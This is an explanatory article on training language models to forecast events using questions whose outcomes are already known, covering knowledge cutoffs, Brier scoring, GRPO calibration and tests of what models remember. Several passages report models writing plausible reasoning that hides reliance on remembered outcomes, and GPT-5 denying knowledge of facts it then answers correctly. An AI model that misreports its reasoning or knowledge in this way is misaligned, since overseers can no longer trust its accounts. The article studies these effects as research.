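# Simulating past knowledge cutoffs to train language models on already-resolved questions

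## Why train a model on questions that are already settled?

Event forecasting means estimating the probability that something will happen, using only what people could know at the time, such as whether a government will fall by spring or whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, can attempt this. Training on large collections of text sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute its replies. In recent years, researchers have begun to train these models specifically for forecasting. They usually ask the model about events whose outcomes they already know, and reward it for giving high probabilities to events that happened and low probabilities to those that didn't.

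The method depends on the model not having learned the outcome. But most settled questions are old enough that the result may be in the model's training text. Researchers have therefore tried to simulate an earlier knowledge cutoff. Some restrict the documents a model can search, and some instruct it to ignore later events. Others attempt unlearning, which changes a trained model, or its outputs, so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

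### One question, from asking to answer

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, explain the field's vocabulary with a question adapted from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events. The question is whether SpaceX will successfully launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. The question date is 12 December 2023, and a forecaster may use only information available by then. Lee and colleagues record the outcome as yes. It became known on 14 March 2024, the resolution date, and the question has been a resolved question since then.

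A model's knowledge cutoff is the latest date its training data cover, as its developer states it. In the SpaceX example the cutoff is 30 November 2023, so the training data cannot include reports of the launch, and the model has to estimate a probability by reasoning. For a model with a cutoff in December 2024, the same question is a pre-cutoff question, meaning one that resolved before the cutoff, and the model's weights may already contain the answer.

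Stated cutoffs are only a rough guide, and some developers state none. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) worked with the Qwen3 models, which have no official cutoff. When asked for their cutoff, the models gave inconsistent dates, most often October 2023 or June 2024, although their developer released them in April 2025. This is why a model's stated cutoff is distinguished from its effective cutoff, the date after which its answers in tests show no knowledge of events.

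### Scoring a forecast and learning from the score

Most of this research grades forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For the SpaceX question:

- a forecast of 70% scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09
- a forecast of 20% scores (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64

Lower is better. A constant 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 the natural mark for a forecaster with no information.

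A forecaster cannot improve the expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance of the event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If the true chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30, which is worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

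Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the Brier score as a training signal. They took 10,000 Polymarket questions, drew a random question date for each between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and collected news headlines from before that date. Outcome-based reinforcement learning, in the version most forecasting work uses, then runs as follows for each question:

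1. The model reads the question and the headlines and writes several separate answers, each ending in a probability. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. Each answer earns a reward, which is its Brier score with a minus sign in front.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each answer.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the wording of above-average answers becomes more likely and the wording of below-average answers less likely.

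Suppose the model gives the SpaceX question four answers: 90%, 70%, 50% and 20%. The rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.25 and −0.64, which average about −0.25. Training reinforces the first two answers, barely affects the third and strongly discourages the fourth, so nobody has to write a good forecast for the model to copy.

A single question gives only a crude training signal, though. If the launch had failed, the 20% answer would have scored best on the same evidence. Each question pushes the model's forecasts towards 0 or 1, and the pushes balance out at honest probabilities only over many questions. Small details of the algorithm can upset that balance. The standard algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. When Turtel and colleagues kept that division and added no other safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts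 fell in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason for this. The spread can depend on which outcome occurred, so the division gives some outcomes more weight than others and shifts the probability that training moves the model towards.

### Why questions run short

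Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, because a second pass taught it the answers. This suggests that a training question is mostly used up after one pass, and new ones arrive slowly. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, note that questions often take weeks or months to resolve, and forecasts about slower developments can take years.

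There are ways to train a model despite the delay. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on live questions for eight consecutive days, which favours questions that settle quickly. Chai and colleagues use no outcomes and instead have a second model grade the forecaster's searching and reasoning against a fixed list of criteria. This removes the wait but requires trusting the grader's assessment of what counts as good reasoning.

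Most researchers instead use events that happened between a model's cutoff and the present, because the outcomes are known but the model has not read about them. This period is short. *Backtesting with LLMs*, an essay from FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, puts the cutoffs of the models worth using mostly within the past year and concludes that a few months of events are workable. Strict selection reduces the supply further. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) selected Polymarket questions that postdated its model's release, had attracted at least $5,000 in trades and still had a market probability between 10% and 90% on the question date. This left 2,113 questions for training.

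The gap also moves, because each new model has a later cutoff and some questions that resolved after its predecessor's cutoff can no longer be used. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, after the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but before that of DeepSeek-V3.2. A fair comparison of the two models can use only questions that resolved after the later cutoff. A dataset built this year will therefore lose much of its use when the next generation of models appears.

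Lee and colleagues see two drawbacks to training an older model instead of a newer one. Newer models forecast better to begin with, and they have more recent background knowledge, which helps on any question where current trends matter.

### What older questions would add

Lee and colleagues give two reasons for wanting questions from before the cutoff. First, far more history lies before any cutoff than after it, so it can supply more questions. Second, the short period after the cutoff may cover only one set of conditions. If every training question about the economy comes from a boom, the model learns how economic indicators behave in a boom and may do badly in a recession.

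We can roughly quantify the first reason using OpenForesight, a dataset that Chandak and colleagues built and used to train forecasting models. One language model wrote up to three questions from each of 248,321 news articles, and a second removed faulty questions and kept at most one per article. This left 52,183 questions with resolution dates from January 2024 to April 2025, or about 3,260 a month over 16 months. The articles came from a public news archive that begins in 2016. If the eight years from 2016 to 2023 gave the same monthly yield, they would add 96 × 3,260, or roughly 313,000 questions.

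This estimate assumes that the archive covers all of 2016, that every earlier month holds as many usable articles, that the same fraction of questions survives the filters, and that nobody processes more articles per month than Chandak and colleagues did. Earlier months may hold fewer usable articles. Chandak and colleagues' collection starts in June 2023, but the final filter removed only about 10,100 questions because they resolved before 2024. That is about 1,440 for each of those seven months, and at that rate eight years would add fewer than 140,000 questions.

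The assumption about processing errs in the other direction. For AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues needed questions that a model released on 28 July 2025 could not have seen answered. They used the same recipe on five outlets, two of which Chandak and colleagues had also used. This produced a set of the same size, 52,183 questions, from seven months of resolution dates, or about 7,450 a month. Eight years at that pace would supply around 715,000. A few hundred thousand, give or take a factor of a little over two, seems a fair guess for news alone. Other sources reach further back. Lee and colleagues cite a set of several hundred thousand questions, generated from Wikipedia, that starts in 1950.

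The AlphaBet figure also weakens the argument that older years are needed to supply enough questions. If seven recent months can yield as many questions as sixteen did before, a laboratory that runs short can process more recent articles before it turns to older years. Variety is the better reason to use older years, because more articles from the same months will not supply a recession or a change of government that did not occur. They may not even supply much independent information, since many economic indicators rise and fall together with the world economy, as Lee and colleagues point out.

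### Replaying the past, and how the future gets in

Researchers pose an old question as if it were still the question date, giving the model only the evidence available then. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment that works this way, lets a model search news up to a chosen past date. It hides the outcome from the model but uses it to score the forecast immediately.

The idea is much older than language models. In finance it is called backtesting. FutureSearch gives the example of a rule that companies worth less than ten times last year's earnings are underpriced. An analyst lists every company that met the rule in past years and works out what an investor would have earned by holding them. The rule contains no knowledge of history, so none has to be removed before the test. Human forecasters also practise on resolved questions, which is called pastcasting, but they have to pick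 questions whose answers they don't know. No trader can reliably say what she would have done before the 2016 Brexit vote, so, as FutureSearch observes, investors judge traders by the returns they go on to earn.

A language model is more like the trader than the rule, and it can also look things up. Information from after the question date can therefore reach a forecast through the model's weights or through the documents it retrieves. Both are called temporal leakage.

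FutureSearch illustrates the retrieval channel with the November 2025 New York mayoral election and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model whose training data end in mid-2025. Without web access, the model has to forecast the winner, but with it, the model would sensibly start by reading about the candidate Zohran Mamdani and immediately find that he had won. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for replaying prediction markets, describes the opposite case. A current model asked who would win the 2022 football World Cup names Argentina with near certainty without searching, because its training text includes reports written after the final.

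The two channels need separate remedies. A frozen corpus, a stored collection of dated documents that does not change after capture, can keep later reports out of the model's searches, but it does not remove what the model already learned in training.

For knowledge stored in a model's weights, Li and colleagues distinguish true ignorance from simulated ignorance. A model is truly ignorant of an outcome when its training data ended before the outcome was known. Simulated ignorance is what researchers hope to produce by instruction, for instance by telling a model whose training data covers the 2024 US presidential election to forecast it using only knowledge available before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the model should forecast such questions no better than comparable ones whose outcomes are not in its training data.

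## What goes wrong when the model remembers the answer?

Lee and colleagues use the term "knowledge cut-off problem" for the main obstacle to training on older questions. A model that has memorized the answer can state it without searching for evidence or reasoning, and still earn at least as high a reward as it would by doing both. Training on the question then doesn't improve its searching or reasoning, the two skills it needs to predict future events.

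That describes a wasted question. The arithmetic of outcome-based reinforcement learning suggests that a remembered question can also make the model worse.

### How the reward favours recall

Suppose the evidence available on the question date supports a 60% probability for an event that later happened, and the model answers the question four times. In two answers it weighs the evidence and states 0.60, for a Brier score of (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. In the other two it recalls a news report from its training data and states 0.99, for a Brier score of 0.0001. The reward is the negative of the Brier score, so the average reward is about −0.08, with the recalled answers about 0.08 above it and the reasoned answers about 0.08 below. Training therefore makes the wording of the recalled answers more likely and the wording of the reasoned answers less likely, even though 0.60 was the best forecast the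 evidence allowed.

After enough questions like this, the model may recall the outcome in all four answers. If they all give a probability of 0.99, they earn the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. The standard form of GRPO can still do harm if the answers differ slightly. If two answers give 0.99 and two give 0.98, their rewards differ by only 0.0003, but GRPO divides that difference by the spread of rewards in the group, which makes the update roughly as large as when the answers were 0.60 and 0.99. This pushes the model from near certainty towards complete certainty.

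A remembered question can do three kinds of harm, and each requires different evidence to establish. The model may learn nothing, because its answers all agree. It may learn to search its memory for the outcome when it should weigh evidence. Or it may become overconfident in general, stating probabilities near 0 or 1 even for events it knows nothing about.

Overconfidence is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose the habit carries over to a future event with a true chance of 60%. A forecast of 0.99 has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.9801, or about 0.39. A forecast of 0.60 would score 0.24 and a constant 50% would score 0.25, so the trained model does worse than a forecaster with no information.

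### Does the habit carry over?

The model might learn only to state the outcome when it remembers one and otherwise to reason as before, which would do little damage on new events. But a training set made up only of remembered questions does nothing to enforce reasoning when memory is missing, because confident answers drawn from accurate memory are never wrong.

If the set also contains unknown questions, training does penalise confident mistakes, and the result depends on how well the model separates what it remembers from what it is guessing. In the worst case, it cannot separate them and learns one level of confidence for both. Suppose its favoured outcome happens every time on remembered questions and 60% of the time on unknown ones. If the training set contains equal numbers of each, the single probability that scores best is 80%. On new events with a 60% chance, that forecast scores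 0.28. If the model remembers more than a quarter of the training questions, it scores worse on those new events than a constant forecast of 50%. Real models can probably tell the difference to some extent, which would reduce the damage.

Indirect evidence suggests that the habits of confidence a model learns on its training questions carry over to other questions. Chandak and colleagues found that training a model on forecasting questions improved its calibration (how closely its stated probabilities match how often it is right) on general tests of factual knowledge and reasoning, which didn't involve future events. Poor calibration could plausibly spread in the same way, though their experiment doesn't test that.

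Overconfidence does not prove that a model is recalling answers, because GRPO can also cause it by dividing by the spread of rewards within each group. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, confirmed this using partly random outcomes, and found that models trained with PPO and RLOO, two related algorithms without the division, stayed well calibrated. Researchers therefore need to remove that division before they can attribute extreme forecasts to memory.

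Learning to recall is harder to detect, because the model can still write what looks like reasoning. Li and colleagues argue that once a model has memorised an outcome, its reasoning becomes a justification for an answer it already has. In one of their examples, a Gemini Flash model told to ignore later events listed the national parliaments that had ratified a decision and gave a probability of 1.00. Models with extra training in reasoning made fewer open references to later events in their explanations, yet their forecasts benefited more from hidden knowledge. Li and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which they think teaches a model to argue plausibly for the remembered answer. They inferred this from how finished models behave and did not test it by training one.

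Reading the explanations more closely may not help much. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a coherent explanation may not be faithful, since a model can reach conclusions that its earlier steps do not support. A checker can find the faulty step in mathematics, but a forecast has no agreed correct derivation to compare it with, as Li and colleagues point out.

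### The probability that nobody observes

Memorised answers do less harm in mathematics than in forecasting. A model that has memorised the answer to a sum will still be right when the sum comes up again. In forecasting, the model should learn what Lee and colleagues call the hidden probability, the chance of the event given the information available on the question date. The hidden probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, so a model that has memorised "heads" from one toss gives a bad forecast even when the identical question comes up again.

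Lee and colleagues work this out for the SpaceX launch by adding an intermediate step. Between the question date in December and the launch in March, an initial test takes place in February. Let π be the chance that the test goes well, β the chance of a successful launch if it does, and α the chance of a successful launch if it does not. The hidden probability in December is then

(1 − π)α + πβ

For example, with π = 0.6, β = 0.8 and α = 0.3, it comes to 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.60. Nobody can observe any of these quantities. Researchers see only that the launch succeeded, so the training label is 1, which is 0.40 away from the number the model should learn. If the launch had failed, the label would have been 0, which is 0.60 away.

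Many similar events would average this error out. If N independent events each have a 60% chance, the share that happen typically differs from 60% by √(0.24/N), which is 49 percentage points for one event and about 5 for a hundred. Lee and colleagues compare using outcomes as labels with using a prediction market's price. The price is usually much closer to the hidden probability of a single event, but it has its own errors. If a market were always 10 points too high, the average outcome would become more accurate than the price after about 24 similar events. It would take nearly a century to hold that many US presidential elections. Lee and colleagues note that elections elsewhere help only partly, because the circumstances differ each time.

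Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much the noise in single outcomes matters. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, under three kinds of reward:

- One copy earned more reward the closer it came to the true answer.
- For another, Levy treated each answer as a percentage and flipped a weighted coin, so that a true answer of 60 became a label of 100 with probability 60% and a label of 0 otherwise.
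- A third copy earned reward only for writing its answer in the required format.

After 512 problems, the copy trained on true answers was right about 75% of the time, the copy trained on coin flips about 65% and the format-only copy about 67.5%. On average, the coin-flip copy did slightly worse than the format-only copy, which had no information about the answers, though the gap was only about one standard deviation between runs. Levy also trained models on the outcomes of real questions from after their cutoff, and those models ended up predicting 50% for every question. Levy later noted that these experiments used the version of GRPO that divides by the group's spread, and that this weakens the results. The experiments probably understate how much a model can learn from outcomes, but they do show how faint the signal is in a small training run.

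When a model remembers outcomes, training rewards recall much more strongly than better judgement. On questions with a 60% chance whose outcomes the model does not know, stating 0.60 rather than 0.50 improves its Brier score by 0.09 when the event happens and worsens it by 0.11 when it does not. The average improvement is 0.01, and it takes about a hundred such questions for that improvement to match its own standard error. A model that recalls the outcome and states 0.99 or 0.01 accordingly scores better than an honest 0.60 every time, by 0.16 when the event happened and 0.36 when it did not. The average improvement from recall is 0.24, which is 24 times the improvement from better judgement.

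The scoring rule still works correctly when a model knows the outcome, because near certainty is then the honest forecast, but a better score no longer indicates a better forecaster. Ye and colleagues prove that maximising the expected reward under a strictly proper score is the same as minimising the sum of two losses, one from failing to find relevant evidence and the other from stating a probability that the evidence found does not support. Their proof assumes that information about the outcome reaches the model only through the dated evidence. A remembered answer breaks this assumption. It can outscore the best possible forecast from all the evidence available at the time, so the model can raise its reward without reducing either loss.

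### Why the damage outlasts the question

Memory also distorts evaluation, sometimes badly. *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, includes tests on share-price trends from January 2023 to June 2024, before the tested models' cutoffs. The models' performance on these tests was on average 147% higher, in relative terms, than on later data they could not have seen. This error affects the scores but does not change the models, and researchers can correct it by dropping the affected questions and recalculating. *WorldReasoner* (2026), another benchmark, excludes any question that opened before the cutoff of the model being tested.

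Training on a remembered question changes the model's weights, and deleting the question from the dataset afterwards does not reverse the change. Researchers can return to a saved copy of the model and start again, but they have to pay for the run again. Chandak and colleagues estimate that their final run took about 1,000 hours of computing on H100s, a type of Nvidia processor. Researchers may also miss the problem if the questions they use to monitor training are old enough for the model to remember. The model's scores will then rise as it gets better at recall, and the researchers may pick the most damaged version as the best one.

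Some evidence suggests that such effects can persist through further training. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tracked false answers that a model had made up and that reinforcement learning had then strengthened. The model kept false answers from early in training as it acquired new ones. After training had strengthened a false answer, the model was also less likely to choose "None of the above" when that option was correct. These findings concern specific false answers rather than forecasts, so they support only by analogy the claim that a habit of recall would last.

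### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures these harms directly. Such an experiment would train one copy of a model on questions whose outcomes it remembers and another copy on comparable questions whose outcomes it does not know, then test both on later events. Making the questions comparable is hard because older and newer questions differ in more than whether the model remembers them. One solution would be to start with questions whose outcomes neither copy knows, teach the outcomes to one copy, and then train both with the same reinforcement learning. Until someone does this, the case against training on remembered questions rests on the mechanism and on indirect evidence.

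The indirect evidence is mixed. Chandak and colleagues found that a model got worse at forecasting when they trained it on questions whose wording often revealed the answer, perhaps because it learned to take that shortcut. An answer stored in the model's weights offers a similar shortcut, but the model has to recall it and may fail to.

Training repeatedly on the same questions is another partial test, because a model can learn the outcomes on the first pass. Repetition made Turtel and colleagues' model overfit severely, but Chandak and colleagues' model trained on each question five times in its final run and still improved on events from later months. This may be because Turtel and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, where the model has only one of two outcomes to memorise, while most of Chandak and colleagues' questions asked for a name or a place. Neither team ran a comparison that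 would confirm this.

Another experiment by Chandak and colleagues gives the best reason to doubt that remembered questions are always harmful. They trained Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, on 20,000 resolved questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The questions covered the previous five years, so many probably resolved before the model's training data ended. Training still improved accuracy and Brier score on yes-or-no questions that resolved between May and July 2025 on Metaculus, a forecasting site.

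This doesn't show that the model learned from questions it remembered. Chandak and colleagues did not check which outcomes it knew, and a fairly small model may recall little about Manifold's more obscure markets. The same training barely improved the Brier score on questions that asked for a name or other short answer, so the model may have mainly learned how to state probabilities for yes-or-no questions.

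Such lessons have some value, and a model can learn them even from a question whose answer it remembers. Turtel and colleagues gave the worst possible score to any answer without a readable probability, whatever the outcome, so the model was trained on every question to finish with a number. But Levy's third copy shows that researchers can reward format without using outcomes, so this is a weak reason to accept the risks of old questions.

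Base rates and the use of evidence are better reasons, provided recall is rare. Suppose again that the event happened, and that the model recalls the outcome in only one of its four answers, where it states 0.99. It states 0.60 in two others and 0.40 in the last, for an average reward of about −0.17. The recalled answer gains the most, but the two answers of 0.60 still score 0.01 above the average, while the answer of 0.40 scores 0.19 below it, so training favours the better reading of the evidence. If the model recalls the outcome in two answers and states 0.60 and 0.40 in the others, the average rises to −0.13 and training discourages both reasoned answers, although it discourages 0.40 more. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing past events that models recall poorly and adding invented events with the opposite outcome, which would make recall rarer or reduce its reward.

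## How can one tell what a model already knows?

Lee and colleagues suggest training only on past events that a model recalls poorly, which requires finding out what it recalls. The easiest method is to compare a question's resolution date with the model's stated cutoff, but a model can know about things after that date and lack knowledge of much that came before.

### Why the stated cutoff is a poor guide

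*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers' published cutoffs are not designed for separating training questions from test questions. A cutoff may cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. Developers then train the model further on newer material, such as users' preferences between answers, which can add a few later facts. When prompted, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gives its cutoff as October 2023, matching OpenAI's documentation, and responds that it has no knowledge of anything from November 2023 onward. Even so, *Pitfalls* warns that a model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff.

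More often the error goes the other way, because coverage thins out before the cutoff. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly US economic figures. For most of the series they tested, the model's error roughly doubled over the year before its April 2024 cutoff. They suggest that the training data contain less about the final months because news reports on a statistic appear at once, but books and academic papers follow months or years later.

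A single cutoff date also doesn't show how a model's knowledge varies by subject. For the 2010s, Claude's typical error was 0.07 percentage points on the unemployment rate, but 1.07 on economic growth and 2.6 on the growth of industrial production. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models on dated news events, found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs and that declared and measured dates can differ by months to years. Some developers declare no cutoff, as with Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

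### Asking the model

The obvious alternative is to ask the model what it knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested how far to trust the reply. Their benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes of Federal Reserve interest-rate policy. They put each fact to a model in four separate prompts. For inflation in June 2023, with 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8% as the candidate values, the prompts were:

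- a plain question, with the four values as options
- a recall question, which offered each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess
- a prediction question, which paired each value in the same way with a claim to know the outcome already or not to know it
- the prediction question again, with an instruction to assume that today is 31 May 2023

GPT-5 answered 76% of the plain questions correctly, where guessing would give about 27%, but it claimed to know only 38% of the facts. It was still right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know, a rate too high to be luck over hundreds of facts. One of these facts was Intel's closing share price for January 2021. GPT-5 denied knowing it, then picked the correct figure, $55.51, from four options. When the prompt told it to predict the same price as if it were the end of December 2020, it again denied knowing the outcome and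 again picked $55.51. Luck could explain this one example, since there were only four options.

Other models overstate what they know. Two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but answered 36% to 37% correctly. Models' claims are still somewhat informative. Within the same period, GPT-5 was 18 percentage points more accurate on facts it claimed to know than on the rest, and GPT-4o was 39 points more accurate. But the claims depend heavily on the wording of the question. When Qian and colleagues added the past date to the prediction question, GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%.

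How closely a model's claims of knowledge match its accuracy also depends on the subject. GPT-5 claimed to know 5% of the share prices but got 59% right, whereas on Federal Reserve decisions the models' claims roughly matched their accuracy. A plausible reason is that a model rarely has grounds for certainty about a price to the cent, though Qian and colleagues did not test this.

### Testing dated facts period by period

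A researcher can ignore what the model claims and look at when its answers stop being right. Qian and colleagues estimate an effective cutoff in this way:

1. Collect facts that each belong to a known month, using the values first published at the time.
2. Correct for answers that need no memory. In 47% of the numerical questions, last month's value also pointed to the right option, so these do not count. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so rises, cuts and unchanged months each get equal weight.
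3. Compute the model's accuracy over a rolling window of two quarters.
4. Set a threshold halfway between chance and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. A model that scored 75% in those years would have a threshold of 51%.
5. Take the last quarter in which accuracy stays above the threshold.

They apply a similar rule to the model's claims of knowledge, which gives a second date.

| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims of knowledge end | Cutoff the model reports | Cutoff the developer states |
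|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

For GPT-5 the dates nearly coincide. For Llama, a model from Meta, measured knowledge ends ten quarters before the stated cutoff.

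Llama may not be safe to train on every question from 2022. The estimate covers only monthly statistics and share prices, which Llama never recalled well, and it could easily remember who won an election held long after its knowledge of exchange rates ran out. Qian and colleagues caution that boundaries for other kinds of events may differ. The threshold marks the point where the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing, so some knowledge can remain beyond it. When they lowered the threshold to a third of the way up from chance, the gap between GPT-4o's estimated and claimed cutoffs changed from one quarter to six.

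The wording of the test can also hide knowledge. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests whether models know about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. Most models that know of the reform still answer from the old map unless the question names the reform, so a test with plain questions would class them as out of date. Counting refusals can cause the opposite error. *LLMLagBench* reports that small models are less likely to decline questions about events after their cutoff, so this method would overestimate what they know. A tester therefore has to check whether the answers are correct.

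Another method does not require asking the model questions. Cheng and colleagues (2024) give a model versions of the same texts from successive months and measure its perplexity, which is how badly it predicts each next word. The month whose version the model predicts best is its effective cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes this procedure and repeats it on newer models. The method requires the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and it gives one date for the training text as a whole without identifying which outcomes the model knows.

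### Asking for details that only memory could supply

Whoever builds a training set has to decide for each question whether the model already knows the outcome. One approach is to ask the model whether it remembers the event and require a detail it could not have inferred, such as a final score or a venue.

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested what models could recall while building Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark. They gave each model the same 100 events from Kalshi, a US prediction market, all of which had closed before October 2023 and so before every model's cutoff. Models recalled entertainment events most reliably. They did badly on weather, such as Miami's highest temperature on 29 August 2023, and on politics, where many questions were about the president's approval rating on a particular day.

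Some models often falsely claimed to recognise events. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported recognising events in every category, but almost all the outcomes they recalled in weather and politics were wrong. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, was right about every economic and political event it claimed to recall. Discarding every question a model claims to recognise would work tolerably for GPT-5 on those subjects, but for Llama 4 Scout it would discard many questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

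A model may recall an event correctly but be imprecise about its date. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% that Olivia Rodrigo's "Vampire" topped the Billboard singles chart on 13 July 2023. It correctly recalled that "Vampire" reached number one and which song it displaced, but it was recalling the chart dated 15 July and treated the two dates as the same.

Yang and colleagues left open how such imprecision affects forecasts. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) studied this in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, using 1,300 Polymarket questions that closed in 2023 and 2024. They asked four models to use any genuine memory of the event, name the outcome, and support it with at least two concrete details. A model with no memory of the event was to say so and not invent anything. A wrong outcome scored 0. If the outcome was right, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the details by searching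 the web, and the answer scored 0.5 if they contained clear errors and 1 if they did not. One model, for example, correctly recalled that Anna Sawai won an Emmy but dated the ceremony 22 September, a week late.

The models named a remembered outcome for 68% to 74% of the questions. For the remaining questions, almost all of which closed before the models' stated cutoffs, they reported no memory or gave no usable answer. If the models' reports were reliable, many of those remaining questions would be candidates for training.

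To test whether memory was linked to forecasting, Bhaskara and colleagues took the ten past questions worded most like each forecasting question and measured how well the model recalled them. Better recall of these similar questions was associated with a better Brier score. However, the forecasting questions were already settled and came from the same two years, so the models may have remembered their outcomes too. A cleaner comparison used questions that were still open, with the market price in place of the unknown outcome. Models with better recall of the similar questions again gave forecasts closer to the price, but the effect was small, and it was not statistically detectable with a logarithmic score as the measure of the gap.

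Bhaskara and colleagues also compared kinds of memory, using partial recall (the right outcome with some wrong details) as the baseline. The model's squared error was about 0.020 higher for each additional neighbour, out of ten, whose outcome it misremembered, and about 0.007 higher for each additional one it didn't remember at all. Fully accurate recall made no detectable difference compared with partial recall. So despite the paper's title, blurred details seem to do little harm, while false memories accompany worse forecasts. They acknowledge that false memories and bad forecasts may have a common cause, such as sparse training data on the subject.

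A filter that counts a question as remembered only when the model's supporting details are correct will let the Emmy question through, even though the model can name the winner.

### Looking for a jump in error

Another method compares a model's forecasts on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff, without mentioning memory in the prompt. A model that relies on evidence should do about equally well on similar questions that resolved just before and just after the cutoff. A sharp rise in error suggests that it was recalling the earlier outcomes. When Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 prediction questions with a declared past date, it was right 83% of the time within its measured period of knowledge and 39% of the time afterwards. Li and colleagues use this kind of jump to compare simulated ignorance with true ignorance.

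The jump is easiest to see when the model's knowledge ends abruptly. If coverage thins out over a year, as Crane and colleagues found, the change is gradual and has other possible explanations. The model's background knowledge is fresher before the cutoff, and the later questions may be harder. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) proposes a more controlled test. It presents the same decision task in four forms, which reveal the historical setting, give only the date, mask it, or move the task to another point in history. If the model's decisions change with the date alone, it is drawing on what it knows about the period. The test also includes tasks dated after the cutoff as a placebo, because a model cannot have hindsight about a period it has never read about.

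These tests are more informative about a collection of questions than about any one of them. Suppose Brier scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.25. With 100 questions on each side of the cutoff, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.035, so a jump of 0.10 would be detectable. But a good forecast on a single question from before the cutoff could come from memory, judgement or luck.

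### What a recall filter can certify

A researcher could drop every question the model claims to remember and train on the rest. Qian and colleagues tried such a filter on their own set of facts. The filter kept 46% of the facts from within GPT-5's period of knowledge, and GPT-5 still answered 75% of those correctly. For facts from after that period that it also claimed not to remember, it answered 33% correctly. If GPT-5 either knew each fact or guessed with 33% accuracy, it knew roughly 63% of the facts that passed the filter. The same calculation gives about 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 7% for GPT-4o and 5% for Llama, though for Llama the filter kept only 22% of the facts.

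By the worst-case arithmetic given earlier, a model trained on questions where it remembers more than a quarter of the outcomes can forecast new events worse than if it always answered 50%. GPT-5's filtered set would be far above that threshold and DeepSeek's slightly above it. Multiple choice may exaggerate the problem, because recognising a price in a list is easier than producing it, although a yes-or-no forecasting question also includes the correct answer among its options.

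A stricter filter could discard any question the model answers suspiciously well, whatever it claims to know. That would catch more, but would also remove questions the model answered well by good reasoning. It would still miss knowledge too vague to produce the outcome, and Crane and colleagues found some signs of such knowledge in Claude's recall of economic growth. They asked Claude for each quarter's figure as first published and told it not to use data from later quarters. They then compared its errors with the following quarter's surprise, which is actual growth minus what professional forecasters had expected. If no later information had reached the answers, the errors and the surprises should have been unrelated.

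Crane and colleagues found no relationship in a direct comparison, but one appeared after they controlled for recent growth and for the growth that forecasters expected. For 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, each percentage point of surprise was associated with an estimate 0.16 points higher for the previous quarter. For 1960 to 1989, the figure was 0.27 points. They found no relationship when they analysed all the years from 1960 to 2024 together, and they call the evidence preliminary.

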